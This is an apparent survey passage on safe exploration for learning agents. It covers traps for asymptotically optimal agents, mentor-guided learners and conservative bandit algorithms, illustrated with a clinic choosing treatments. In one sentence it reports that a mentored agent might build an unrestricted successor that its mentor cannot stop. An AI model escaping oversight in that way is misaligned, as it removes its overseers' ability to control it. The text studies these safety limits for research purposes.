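These two premises imply that the agent must keep trying every behaviour that a program can specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a lever but pulls it only ten times. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the eleventh pull, after which every reward is 1 forever. This environment is absurd but computable. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never makes the eleventh pull. In the second environment, pulling the lever again would give it a value of 1, but its actual value stays clearly below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which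 contradicts the first premise. The same argument works for any number of pulls, and for behaviours that last many steps.

Suppose a course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it in a certain recurring situation. The agent keeps trying it, and its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000.

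The agent can escape destruction only if, after some time, it no longer meets a recognisable situation in which it could destroy itself with any fixed probability. The same reasoning shows that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible in this sense. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself, since a person can do so with a pen.

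One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't know for certain and might be missing out on a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem covers agents that must succeed in every computable environment, however unlikely. An agent that is allowed to neglect unlikely environments doesn't have to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. At first the agent assigns a 50% chance to the second action ever giving a reward, and a single try is worthwhile. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, this probability drops to about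 1%, and further tries are no longer worthwhile. The agent may then miss the better action forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in view of their theorem.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent could do useful work before either outcome occurs. And the second outcome need not be bad. If someone permanently fenced off every dangerous place, the agent would be "incapacitated" in the technical sense but could still be useful. Cohen and colleagues note that parents do something similar when they try to make their children's surroundings nearly ergodic for some years: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

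The theorem shows that a learner facing possible traps should not aim for optimal behaviour in every conceivable world, though it doesn't show that every curious agent is doomed. Michael Cohen is blunter in an online post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or some other trusted entity.

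### Adding losses and multiplying risks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a different goal. By a catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The payoff μₜ in step t is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that step, provided that none has happened before. The learner's chance of getting through all T steps is then the product

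μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T,

whereas ordinary regret depends on the sum of the payoffs.

The product can be tiny even when the sum is high. A learner that runs a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps has an average payoff of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A learner may even meet the usual standard of success and still be doomed. Suppose it runs a risk of 1/√T in every step, where T is the planned length of the run. Compared with a perfectly safe policy, its average regret is also 1/√T, which tends to zero as runs get longer. But its chance of survival is roughly e^(−√T), which tends to zero as well. The risk per step has to shrink faster than 1/T for the chance of survival to approach 1:

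| Risk per step | Survival over 10,000 steps | Survival over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 99% | 99.9% |

Plaut and colleagues therefore require "subconstant" regret, meaning that total regret over a run of T steps must tend to zero as T grows. The usual standard, "sublinear" regret, requires only that the average regret per step tend to zero.

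### Learning by asking for help

The learner can't find out about these risks by taking them, so Plaut and colleagues give it a mentor. At each step, the learner sees a description x of its situation and either acts on its own or asks what the mentor would do. It never sees its payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to tend to zero while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

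The learner must also be able to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. The authors assume what they call local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a constant L such that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two descriptions. Plaut and colleagues give an example in the 2025 paper: a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

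Even with a mentor and local generalization, the problem has no general solution. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which a learner asks the mentor tends to zero, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. Local generalization limits the danger of a wrong guess, and with L = 1 the average risk of catastrophe is 1 in 40,000 each time the learner acts on one. But it does so about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

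The result changes if the mentor's policy is simple enough. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. Their algorithm asks the mentor at random times and gives more weight to the policies that agree with the answers. Before acting on its own, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low and the similarity check limits the danger of each one, so the total regret tends to zero.

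This result covers only survival. The 2025 paper adds rewards and lets the learner's actions determine its later states, in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Plaut and colleagues now compare two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the learner, so getting trapped no longer lowers the standard by which they judge the learner. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the learner's regret grows by a full unit at every later step.

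Their proof divides the regret into two parts: the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the loss from being in worse states than the mentor. An algorithm must keep both parts small if it avoids catastrophe under every definition that fits the assumptions, because one such definition is "ending up where the mentor would not". The learner therefore earns nearly as much as the mentor while needing less and less help. The authors believe this may be the first proof that an agent can do so in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

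The learner may take extremely long to become independent, though. The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1. When n is 10, it is more than half a million questions, and the rate falls to one question in ten steps only after 10²² steps. The paper describes its algorithm as "not ready for practical usage", but says that an initial set of data should reduce the number of questions considerably.

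### Mentee and its successor

Cohen and colleagues had already designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and mentor policies. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. Because the amount to learn is finite, the probability of handing over tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and can do better.

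Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and a mentor that knows every trap is the best possible case.

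Mentee's safety guarantee covers only its exploration, a serious gap that the paper acknowledges. When Mentee acts on its own in pursuit of reward, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and fall into a trap.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to close this gap. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers give it a prior belief that they could drop to −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret relative to its best mentor is sublinear. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own is never the first to cause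 an event that a short program can describe, so it won't cause a disaster of this kind if the mentors never do.

The required L doubles with every extra bit in the description of the event. For a description of 100 bits, L must be about 10³⁰ times a constant. The bound on lost reward grows with the square of L, so even if the constant were 1, the bound would be uninformative for more than 10¹⁸⁰ steps. The agent is also uncomputable in its exact form, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

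### How much the mentor has to provide

All these results depend on the quality of the mentor. Subconstant regret means the learner is nearly as safe as the mentor, so it doesn't make the learner safe if the mentor is dangerous. A doctor who makes one fatal error in 10,000 decisions on average has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, and a learner with this doctor as its mentor has no better guarantee. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is none, they suggest it may be better not to build the application.

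With these methods, the mentor has to avoid dangerous actions but does not need to recognise them. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage over systems in which a supervisor vetoes the learner's choices. A supervisor may fail to see that a strange and complicated sequence of actions is dangerous, but would never carry it out unprompted.

But the mentor may have to take over in a situation the learner created. A backup driver who never speeds might not know how to handle a car that is already going too fast. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee requires mentors to remain safe even after other policies have acted, and that researchers still need to study how feasible this is.

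The learner also has to recognize when to ask for help. The results on local generalization assume that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. In the clinic, two patients may have the same age, weight and symptoms, but only one is allergic to penicillin. If the description omits allergies, the learner will treat the allergic patient as familiar and won't ask. Plaut and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

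Copying a mentor closely can also limit what the learner achieves. The learner is guaranteed only to match the mentor, so a clinic whose mentor always prescribes the standard treatment may never discover that treatment 1 is better. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that partly avoids this limit. The learner can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But this result requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment. The mentor must also try the better treatment first, so someone still has to judge that the trial is safe.

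Finally, the mentor has to answer before the learner acts. This is feasible when a doctor supervises treatment decisions, but much less so when a system makes thousands of decisions a second. When nobody can answer in time, the learner has to rely on information it already has, such as the clinic's records of its standard treatment.

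## How can a learner explore without falling below a known baseline?

The clinic knows from its records roughly how many patients it would have cured without experimenting, so it can limit how far it falls below that number. Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a constraint on bandit algorithms, and later work on conservative exploration mostly builds on theirs.

### The constraint and the budget

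The learner starts with a baseline arm, number 0, and a tolerance α. After every round t it must satisfy

μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where μ(Iₛ) is the true average reward of the arm it used in round s. With α = 0.1, this is the clinic's minimum of 0.45 cures per patient.

The budget is the left side minus the right side, so the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Each patient on the standard treatment adds αμ₀ = 0.05 to it. Treatment 1 adds 0.15 per patient, and each of the three poor treatments subtracts 0.05 per patient. The clinic doesn't know the last two figures, so it has to allow for the possibility that they are worse.

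### Conservative UCB

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, goes through three steps for each patient:

1. Find the treatment J with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 would.
2. Work out the worst plausible budget if the patient gets J. This counts every use of every treatment so far, and the proposed use of J, at the treatment's current lower confidence bound.
3. If the result is not negative, use J. Otherwise use the standard treatment.

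In symbols, the worst plausible budget is

ξₜ = Σᵢ Tᵢ · Lᵢ + L_J − (1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where Tᵢ is the number of earlier uses of treatment i and Lᵢ is its lower bound. The standard treatment has L₀ = 0.5. An untried treatment has a lower bound of 0, since a cure rate cannot be negative.

The clinic's first decisions follow from arithmetic alone:

| Patient | Certified cures if this patient gets an untried treatment | Required | Decision |
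|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | standard |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.05 | standard |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.50 | experiment |
| 11 | 4.5 | 4.95 | standard |
| 19 | 8.5 | 8.55 | standard |
| 20 | 9.0 | 9.00 | experiment |

After one use, the confidence interval for the treatment given to patient 10 is still so wide that its lower bound stays at 0, whether or not the patient recovered. The second experiment therefore can't happen until patient 20, the third until patient 30, and so on. For any tolerance α, the first experiment comes at round 1/α.

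At this stage, Conservative UCB works much like a company that tests a new web page on 10% of its visitors. Unlike the company, it recalculates the value of its past choices as evidence comes in. When a treatment's lower bound rises, the algorithm assigns a higher value to all earlier uses of that treatment, so the clinic can experiment more often.

How soon this happens depends on the width of the confidence bounds. The simplest margin in the paper, for an arm with s uses, is √(2 ln(Ks³/δ) / s). It allows for noisier rewards than a yes-or-no result can produce, so a clinic that counts cures can halve it. Suppose the clinic does so, δ = 0.05, and the observed cure rates match the true ones. Treatment 1's lower bound then becomes positive after 19 uses, at about patient 460, and the one-in-ten schedule begins to loosen. By about patient 2,300, the clinic has given the standard treatment to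 roughly 1,700 people, treatment 1 to 400 and each poor treatment to 60. From then on, the budget rarely runs short, and the clinic behaves as it would under plain optimism.

By the same estimate, the clinic's true budget at patient 2,300 is about 136 cures, but the budget it can prove is close to zero. It has used the standard treatment far more often than the constraint required because it assumes that every treatment has its lowest plausible cure rate at the same time.

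Wu and colleagues suggest a variant that falls back on the arm with the highest lower bound, which may by then be better than the default. They argue that this can help by at most a constant factor. It would change nothing in the clinic, because treatment 1 needs about 1,300 uses before its lower bound passes 0.5, and by then the budget no longer restricts the learner's choices.

### What caution costs

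The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save first and explore later. The learner uses only the default until its budget covers the most that an ordinary UCB algorithm could lose in the whole run, then switches to UCB for good. To save up for each cure that UCB might lose, the clinic must give 1/(αμ₀) = 20 patients the standard treatment. The worst-case regret of UCB over n rounds is of order √(Kn · ln(ln n / δ)), which is about 456 cures for 10,000 patients if the omitted constant is 1. The clinic would then keep about its first 9,100 patients on the standard treatment. In general, BudgetFirst can multiply the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀).

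Conservative UCB only adds to the regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret after n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀).

K is the number of alternatives to the default. L, without a subscript, is a logarithmic factor that grows very slowly with the number of rounds. For the margin above, it is 2 ln(Kn³/δ). The first term is the loss that an unconstrained UCB algorithm may also incur. The second is the additional loss due to the constraint. The second term barely grows with the number of rounds while the first keeps growing, so it becomes a smaller share of the total over a long run. It is proportional to 1/α, so halving the tolerance doubles it.

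The constraint holds if all the confidence bounds are correct, because the true budget is then at least as large as the worst plausible one. The learner uses an alternative only when the worst plausible budget is not negative, and every use of the default raises the true budget, so the true budget never becomes negative.

For the regret, the proof first limits the use of bad alternatives, by the same argument as for UCB1: arm i gets at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 uses. It remains to count the uses of the default. In the last round in which the learner falls back on the default, the worst plausible budget must be negative, so the credit from all earlier default rounds, αμ₀T₀, is smaller than the amount that the alternatives have used up, plus at most 1. Alternative i has used up at most

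Tᵢ · ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(L · Tᵢ).

The square root term accounts for uncertainty. If the arm is worse than the required level, the other term is positive and grows with use, but UCB soon stops choosing the arm. If the arm is better, the other term is negative and eventually outweighs the square root. For treatment 1 the expression is √(L · T₁) − 0.15 · T₁, which peaks at L/0.6 and then falls. The total across the alternatives is therefore bounded, and the bound depends on the length of the run only through L. Dividing it by αμ₀ bounds the number of default rounds, and multiplying the result by Δ₀ bounds their regret.

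As with UCB1, the bound is much looser than a realistic estimate. With the paper's own margins, the clinic must treat about 300,000 patients before the detailed form of the bound guarantees less regret than never experimenting. By the estimate above, the clinic loses about 270 cures over 10,000 patients, about 170 in the 1,700 default rounds and another 100 or so from the poor treatments, while a clinic that never experiments loses 1,000.

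BudgetFirst fares badly only because it saves too much. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much credit a learner needs. If the regret of UCB after m rounds of exploration is at most 4.56√m, which gives the 456 cures above for m = 10,000, the exploring clinic falls below the required level by at most

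4.56√m − 0.15m,

because the required level of 0.45 is 0.15 below the cure rate of the best treatment. This shortfall peaks at about 35 cures after 231 patients and is gone after about 920. The clinic can save up 35 cures in about 700 patients instead of 9,100, and the figure does not depend on how long the run lasts. But it has to know how much better the best treatment is than the standard one. Otherwise it must assume no difference at all, which means saving for about 2,100 patients.

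Yang and colleagues also show that a learner can do without this knowledge if it checks lower confidence bounds during learning, much as Conservative UCB does. In their analysis, the added regret is KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), ignoring logarithms. This is well below KL/(αμ₀) when the baseline is nearly the best option, because each round spent on the baseline then adds little regret.

### Why no algorithm escapes the price

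Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound for any learner that keeps its expected total above the required level. Take a world in which every alternative is worse than the default by a small amount Δ, and K further worlds in each of which one alternative is better by Δ instead. To tell these worlds apart, the learner has to try each alternative about 1/(4Δ²) times, which in the first world costs K/(4Δ) altogether. If the tolerance is strict and Δ is small enough, the constraint forbids a loss of that size. The learner must then explore less, and in some other world it misses the better arm. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least

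K / (51.5 · αμ₀) or √(Kn) / 7.2, whichever is larger.

The two expressions have the same form as the terms in the upper bound, so no algorithm can improve on that bound in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For the clinic, with 10,000 patients and a tolerance of 10%, the first expression is less than 2 cures and the second is 28. The constraint raises the lower bound only when the tolerance is below about 0.6%.

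Yang and colleagues later found a simpler proof that covers more cases. On a hard enough problem, every learner's exploration must fall short by an amount that follows the same kind of curve as in their analysis of BudgetFirst. Every learner therefore needs credit equal to the curve's peak. Up to constants and logarithms, that much credit is both necessary and sufficient.

Wu and colleagues proved their lower bound assuming only that the learner meets the requirement in the last round. Checking the total only at the end therefore doesn't improve the worst-case rate, but it can lower regret considerably in practice. In their simulations, an earlier algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS, which guarantees a good total only at the end, had very low regret but failed to meet the requirement in the early rounds.

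### The simulations and an unknown baseline

The simulations used the clinic's five averages, with about 4,000 runs per setting. In one experiment, with the length fixed at 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB did worse relative to plain UCB as the tolerance approached zero. In the other, with the tolerance fixed at 10%, Conservative UCB became nearly as good as plain UCB as the runs got longer. These are small synthetic tests on a single set of averages, and they mainly confirm that the algorithm behaves as the theorem predicts.

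A version of the algorithm that is not given the baseline's average reward in advance did only slightly worse in tests, and its regret bound is of the same order. It estimates the baseline's reward as it would any other arm's. While alternatives make up more than a share α of the rounds, it uses the upper confidence bound as the baseline's value, because a better baseline means a stricter requirement. The early schedule stays the same, because if nine patients in ten get the standard treatment, their cures alone satisfy a 10% tolerance, whatever the cure rate is.

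### When rewards follow no fixed average

So far each arm has had a fixed average reward. Wu and colleagues also consider an adversary who sets the rewards of the alternatives in every round, knowing the learner's strategy but not its random choices. Only the default keeps a fixed, known reward. Confidence bounds don't help here because past rewards don't reliably predict future ones. The learner adds up the rewards it has received. It follows an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm whenever this total would stay above the required level even if the next reward were zero, and otherwise uses the default.

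Their bound on the added loss rises from KL/(αμ₀) to about KL²/(αμ₀)². In the clinic, a factor of 20 becomes a factor of 400. They could not say whether the problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound.

Later work on adversaries has mostly studied a stricter requirement, that the learner's total loss relative to the baseline stay below a fixed number instead of a percentage. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite a 2015 result by Lattimore that a learner cannot meet this requirement and also have sublinear regret when the baseline is a single action. They show that both are possible if the baseline is random and gives every action some minimum probability.

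Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm, whose share starts very small. When the baseline looks sufficiently worse than the best alternative, a new phase begins, and the learning algorithm restarts with twice the share. By the algorithm's estimates, which are right on average, phase k can lose at most 2^(k−1) relative to the baseline, and a phase that ends in a doubling has gained at least 2^(k−1). A learner in its fourth phase has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 from the first three and can lose at most 8, so in expectation it is never more than 1 behind the baseline. The regret relative to the best action is of order √T over T rounds, up to logarithms, but it also grows as the smallest probability the baseline gives any action shrinks. Müller and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable.

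The algorithm has to know the number of rounds in advance. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removes this requirement and lets the expected loss relative to the baseline grow logarithmically. The learner chooses combinations, such as a route made up of several roads, and sees the loss from each part. The baseline doesn't have to use every route, but the routes it uses must together cover every road.

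Both results rely on a baseline that explores, so each round spent on it gives the learner some information about the alternatives. The clinic's default rounds earn credit but give no information about treatments 1 to 4. A clinic could adopt a baseline that gives each untested treatment to 1% of patients, but it would first have to justify that baseline. Hu and colleagues also point out that their protection holds in expectation at any chosen time. This is weaker in one respect than the constraint in Conservative UCB, which holds with high probability at all times together.

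A learner can gain even less information from its default when it sees only comparisons. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two options and observes which one the user prefers. If the learner falls back on showing the baseline twice, the user's choice is random and provides no information, just when the learner is most uncertain. The paper's algorithm instead pairs the baseline with an informative alternative. This counts as safe because the safety constraint applies only to the better option in each pair, so the user may still see one poor option every time.

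### Expected rewards and rewards received

Conservative UCB's guarantee applies to the average cure rates of the chosen treatments, and the actual cure rate can fall well below that average. Suppose nine patients get the standard treatment and the tenth gets one that cures 40%. The expected number of cures is 4.9, which meets the required 4.5, but there is about a 40% chance that four or fewer patients are cured. Most of this risk is ordinary luck, since it would be 38% with the standard treatment alone.

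A company with debts to pay may care more about the money it has received than about expected revenue. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) therefore require that the total of the rewards received, rather than of the averages behind them, stay above (1 − α)μ₀t in every round, with certainty and not just with high probability. Their algorithm, GenCB, lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the next arm if the total would stay high enough even if that arm yielded nothing. Otherwise it plays the default. Wu and colleagues had already used the same check when an adversary sets the rewards. Du and colleagues apply it to arms with fixed averages and prove that the expected regret exceeds that of the ordinary algorithm by at most a constant, however long the run.

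GenCB is often less cautious than Conservative UCB because it counts each success in full immediately. Suppose the clinic counts each standard patient as half a cure. Its first experiment again comes at patient 10. If that patient recovers, the total is 5.5, and the clinic can experiment on the next two patients even if the treatment fails both times. If patient 10 does not recover, the clinic has to wait until patient 20. Du and colleagues compared the algorithms on problems with 24 to 144 alternatives, a default reward of 0.7 and alternatives with average rewards from 0.8 down to 0.2. Plain UCB fell below the baseline early on. GenCB and Conservative UCB roughly matched or beat it, and GenCB had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it used the default less.

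The certainty depends on the assumption that the default gives a known, constant reward. Du and colleagues say that the reward may also vary within a known range, provided its lowest value is above zero. A bank deposit, their example from finance, meets this condition. They also name health care as an application, but the standard treatment doesn't meet the condition because it fails half the time. A clinic that never experiments therefore has an even chance of being below the required level after its first patient. The clinic can still run GenCB if it counts each standard treatment as half a cure, but the guarantee then covers the sum of actual cures from experimental treatments and expected cures from standard ones.

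Garcelon and colleagues keep the constraint on expected reward but estimate the total by adding up the rewards received and subtracting a single allowance for luck. Good and bad luck partly cancel in a sum, so this avoids some of the excess caution of valuing every arm at its worst plausible rate.

### Whose losses the budget covers

None of these versions protects the individual patient. A fatal reaction in one patient in 500 hardly changes the budget, just as it hardly changes an average reward. If the clinic again scored a death as −100, an untried treatment might be worth −100 on average, and Conservative UCB would not risk its first experiment until patient 2,010. The same penalty led to more experiments under plain optimism, so the budget does restrain the learner here. But with one experiment in about 2,000 patients, the clinic would learn almost nothing, and it would still be offsetting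 the possible death of one person against the successes of 2,009 others.

Like regret, the constraint pools outcomes across patients, which suits a company better than it suits patients. The constraint also weakens as credit builds up. After 10,000 patients on treatment 1, the clinic's true budget is about 1,500 cures, enough to cover 3,333 patients in a row on a treatment that cures nobody. Conservative UCB would soon stop using such a treatment. But if the clinic added a new, untested drug at that point, the budget would not delay its use, and its first patients would have no more protection than under UCB1.

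The alternative is to forbid saving, as Khezeli and Bitar do by limiting every step. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) distinguishes constraints on a running total, which depend on history, from limits that apply to each round separately. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the second kind to a baseline, so every action must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Under this rule, the clinic could never use treatments 2, 3 and 4, because they cure 40% of patients and the rule requires 45%. It could try treatment 1, the best one, only if something other than trying it showed that it cures at least 45% of patients.

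## Does the baseline guarantee survive when situations differ and actions have consequences?

So far, the clinic has treated its patients as interchangeable and each visit as separate from the next. Real treatments help some patients more than others, and they affect a patient's condition at the next visit. The previous section's method still works in outline: the learner proposes an optimistic choice, computes the worst plausible total, and uses the baseline if that total is too low. But the worst case becomes harder to compute, and the learner may have to use the baseline for much longer.

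### Patients who differ

A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner sees some information, such as a patient's age and test results, before it chooses. If the clinic ran Conservative UCB separately for every kind of patient, it would have to start from nothing each time. A linear model lets it carry results over from one kind to another. The model describes each pairing of a patient with a treatment by d numbers, or features, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

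r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d = ⟨θ, φ⟩.

The features φ vary from patient to patient, but the unknown weights θ are the same for everyone.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the baseline constraint to this model. The baseline is now a policy that may choose different treatments for different patients. The learner's expected total must always be at least 1 − α times what that policy would have earned with the same patients. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, takes the baseline's expected reward for each patient from past records. These records don't reveal all the weights, because they cover only the treatments the baseline chose.

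After each experiment, CLUCB fits the weights to the results by least squares. Around this estimate it draws a confidence set, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. It proposes the treatment that would do best under the most favourable weights in the set. Then it looks for the least favourable weights, and goes ahead only if

min ⟨θ, z + φ⟩ + B ≥ (1 − α) · (the baseline's expected total up to and including this patient).

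The minimum is over all weights in the confidence set. The vector z is the sum of the feature vectors from all earlier experiments, φ is the feature vector of the proposed experiment, and B is the expected reward from the rounds in which CLUCB used the baseline.

This check can be less pessimistic than one that takes the worst case for each experiment separately, because a single set of weights has to account for every experiment. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are young and half are old, and the clinic knows that a new treatment cures 50% of patients overall but not which group it suits better. The cure rate could be as low as 30% in either group, but it would then be 70% in the other. If ten young and ten old patients are treated, taking the worst case for each group separately gives 6 expected cures, while any single set of weights gives 10.

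With probability at least 1 − δ, CLUCB satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret after T rounds is at most of order

d√T + d²Δ_max / (αr(αr + Δ_min)),

ignoring logarithms. Here r is the lowest expected reward that the baseline gives any patient, and Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the baseline and the best treatment. The first term is the regret of an ordinary linear UCB algorithm. The second is the price of caution, and it doesn't grow with the number of patients, because CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times.

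That number can still be very large. Suppose there are four features, the standard treatment cures half the patients of every kind, and the best alternative always cures 10 percentage points more. With a tolerance of 10%, δ = 0.05 and weights and features of length at most 1, the theorem allows about 48 million rounds on the baseline.

The simulations by Kazerouni and colleagues gave far more favourable results than this bound. They used 100 arms with four features each, with the tenth-best arm as the baseline. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while ordinary linear UCB often did, especially when the tolerance was small. CLUCB's average regret stayed level at first, while the algorithm followed the baseline, and then approached that of linear UCB.

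### Most of the cost comes from a loose check

Garcelon and colleagues found that most of the reward lost by Conservative UCB is avoidable. When they gave the algorithm the arms' true averages, but only for its safety check, its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB. Most of the loss therefore came from underestimating what past experiments had earned rather than from the constraint itself.

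This is why their algorithm, CLUCB2, counts the rewards received minus the allowance for luck mentioned earlier. After m experiments, the allowance is

σ√(2mL) + 2L/3, where L = ln(3m²/δ)

and σ measures the noise in a single reward. For 1,000 experiments that each end in a cure or a failure, with δ = 0.05, it comes to about 107 cures, however many features the model has. The corresponding margin in CLUCB grows with the number of features. It can reach about 130 cures with four features and 530 with a hundred. CLUCB2 still needs the confidence set to judge the next treatment, about which it may know little.

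CLUCB2 can also choose another treatment when the most promising one fails the check. CLUCB returns to the baseline in that case, but CLUCB2 picks the treatment with the highest upper bound among those that pass, provided that this bound is above the baseline's reward. The patient may then get something better than the baseline, and the learner gains information that another baseline round might not have given it.

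Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on 70 random bandit problems with ten arms, a tolerance of 5% and a million rounds. On the problem where CLUCB2's advantage was smallest, the new check alone cut regret by 43% compared with Conservative UCB, the new choice of arm alone cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. With 30 actions and 100 features, regret was 38% lower than with CLUCB, mostly because of the new choice of action. In a simulation based on people's ratings of 40 jokes, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The proven regret bounds for both algorithms are of the same order, so the evidence for the improvement comes from experiments.

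### When a weighted sum is not enough

A linear model can't represent a drug that works only at moderate doses, or only in combination with another, unless it includes the right features. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, drop the linear assumption. They assume that the true relationship belongs to a known class of functions, and that a prediction method can do nearly as well as the best function in that class. Reg(T) is the method's excess squared error over T rounds. As before, the learner must also know the baseline's expected results.

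The paper counts costs instead of rewards, so the learner's expected total cost may exceed the baseline's by at most a share α. When the baseline is good, this is much stricter than the same tolerance on rewards. If the standard treatment cured 90% of patients, a 10% tolerance on cures would let the cure rate fall to 81%, but a 10% tolerance on failures would let it fall only to 89%.

Reliable confidence bounds are hard to obtain for general functions, so the paper's main algorithm, C-SquareCB, does not use them. It predicts the cost of each of K arms, then draws one at random. An arm whose predicted cost exceeds the lowest by a gap g is drawn with probability 1/(K + γg), and the arm with the lowest prediction gets the remaining probability. With accurate predictions and γ = 100, the clinic's learner would propose treatment 1 for 81% of patients, the standard treatment for 7% and each poor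 treatment for 4%.

Before using the proposed arm, C-SquareCB adds up its predicted cost, the predicted costs of earlier experiments, the known costs of earlier baseline rounds and an allowance for error of

16√(m(Reg(m) + ln(4/δ))),

where m is the number of earlier experiments. If the sum is more than 1 + α times the baseline's total cost, it uses the baseline. Taken literally, the allowance is very strict. Even with the smallest value of Reg that the theorem permits, which is 1, it jumps from 0 to about 37 after the clinic's first experiment. The clinic would have to wait until about patient 740 for the second.

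The regret bound has the familiar shape. Ignoring logarithms, it is of order

√(KT · Reg(T)) + K · Reg(T) / (αy(αy + Δ)),

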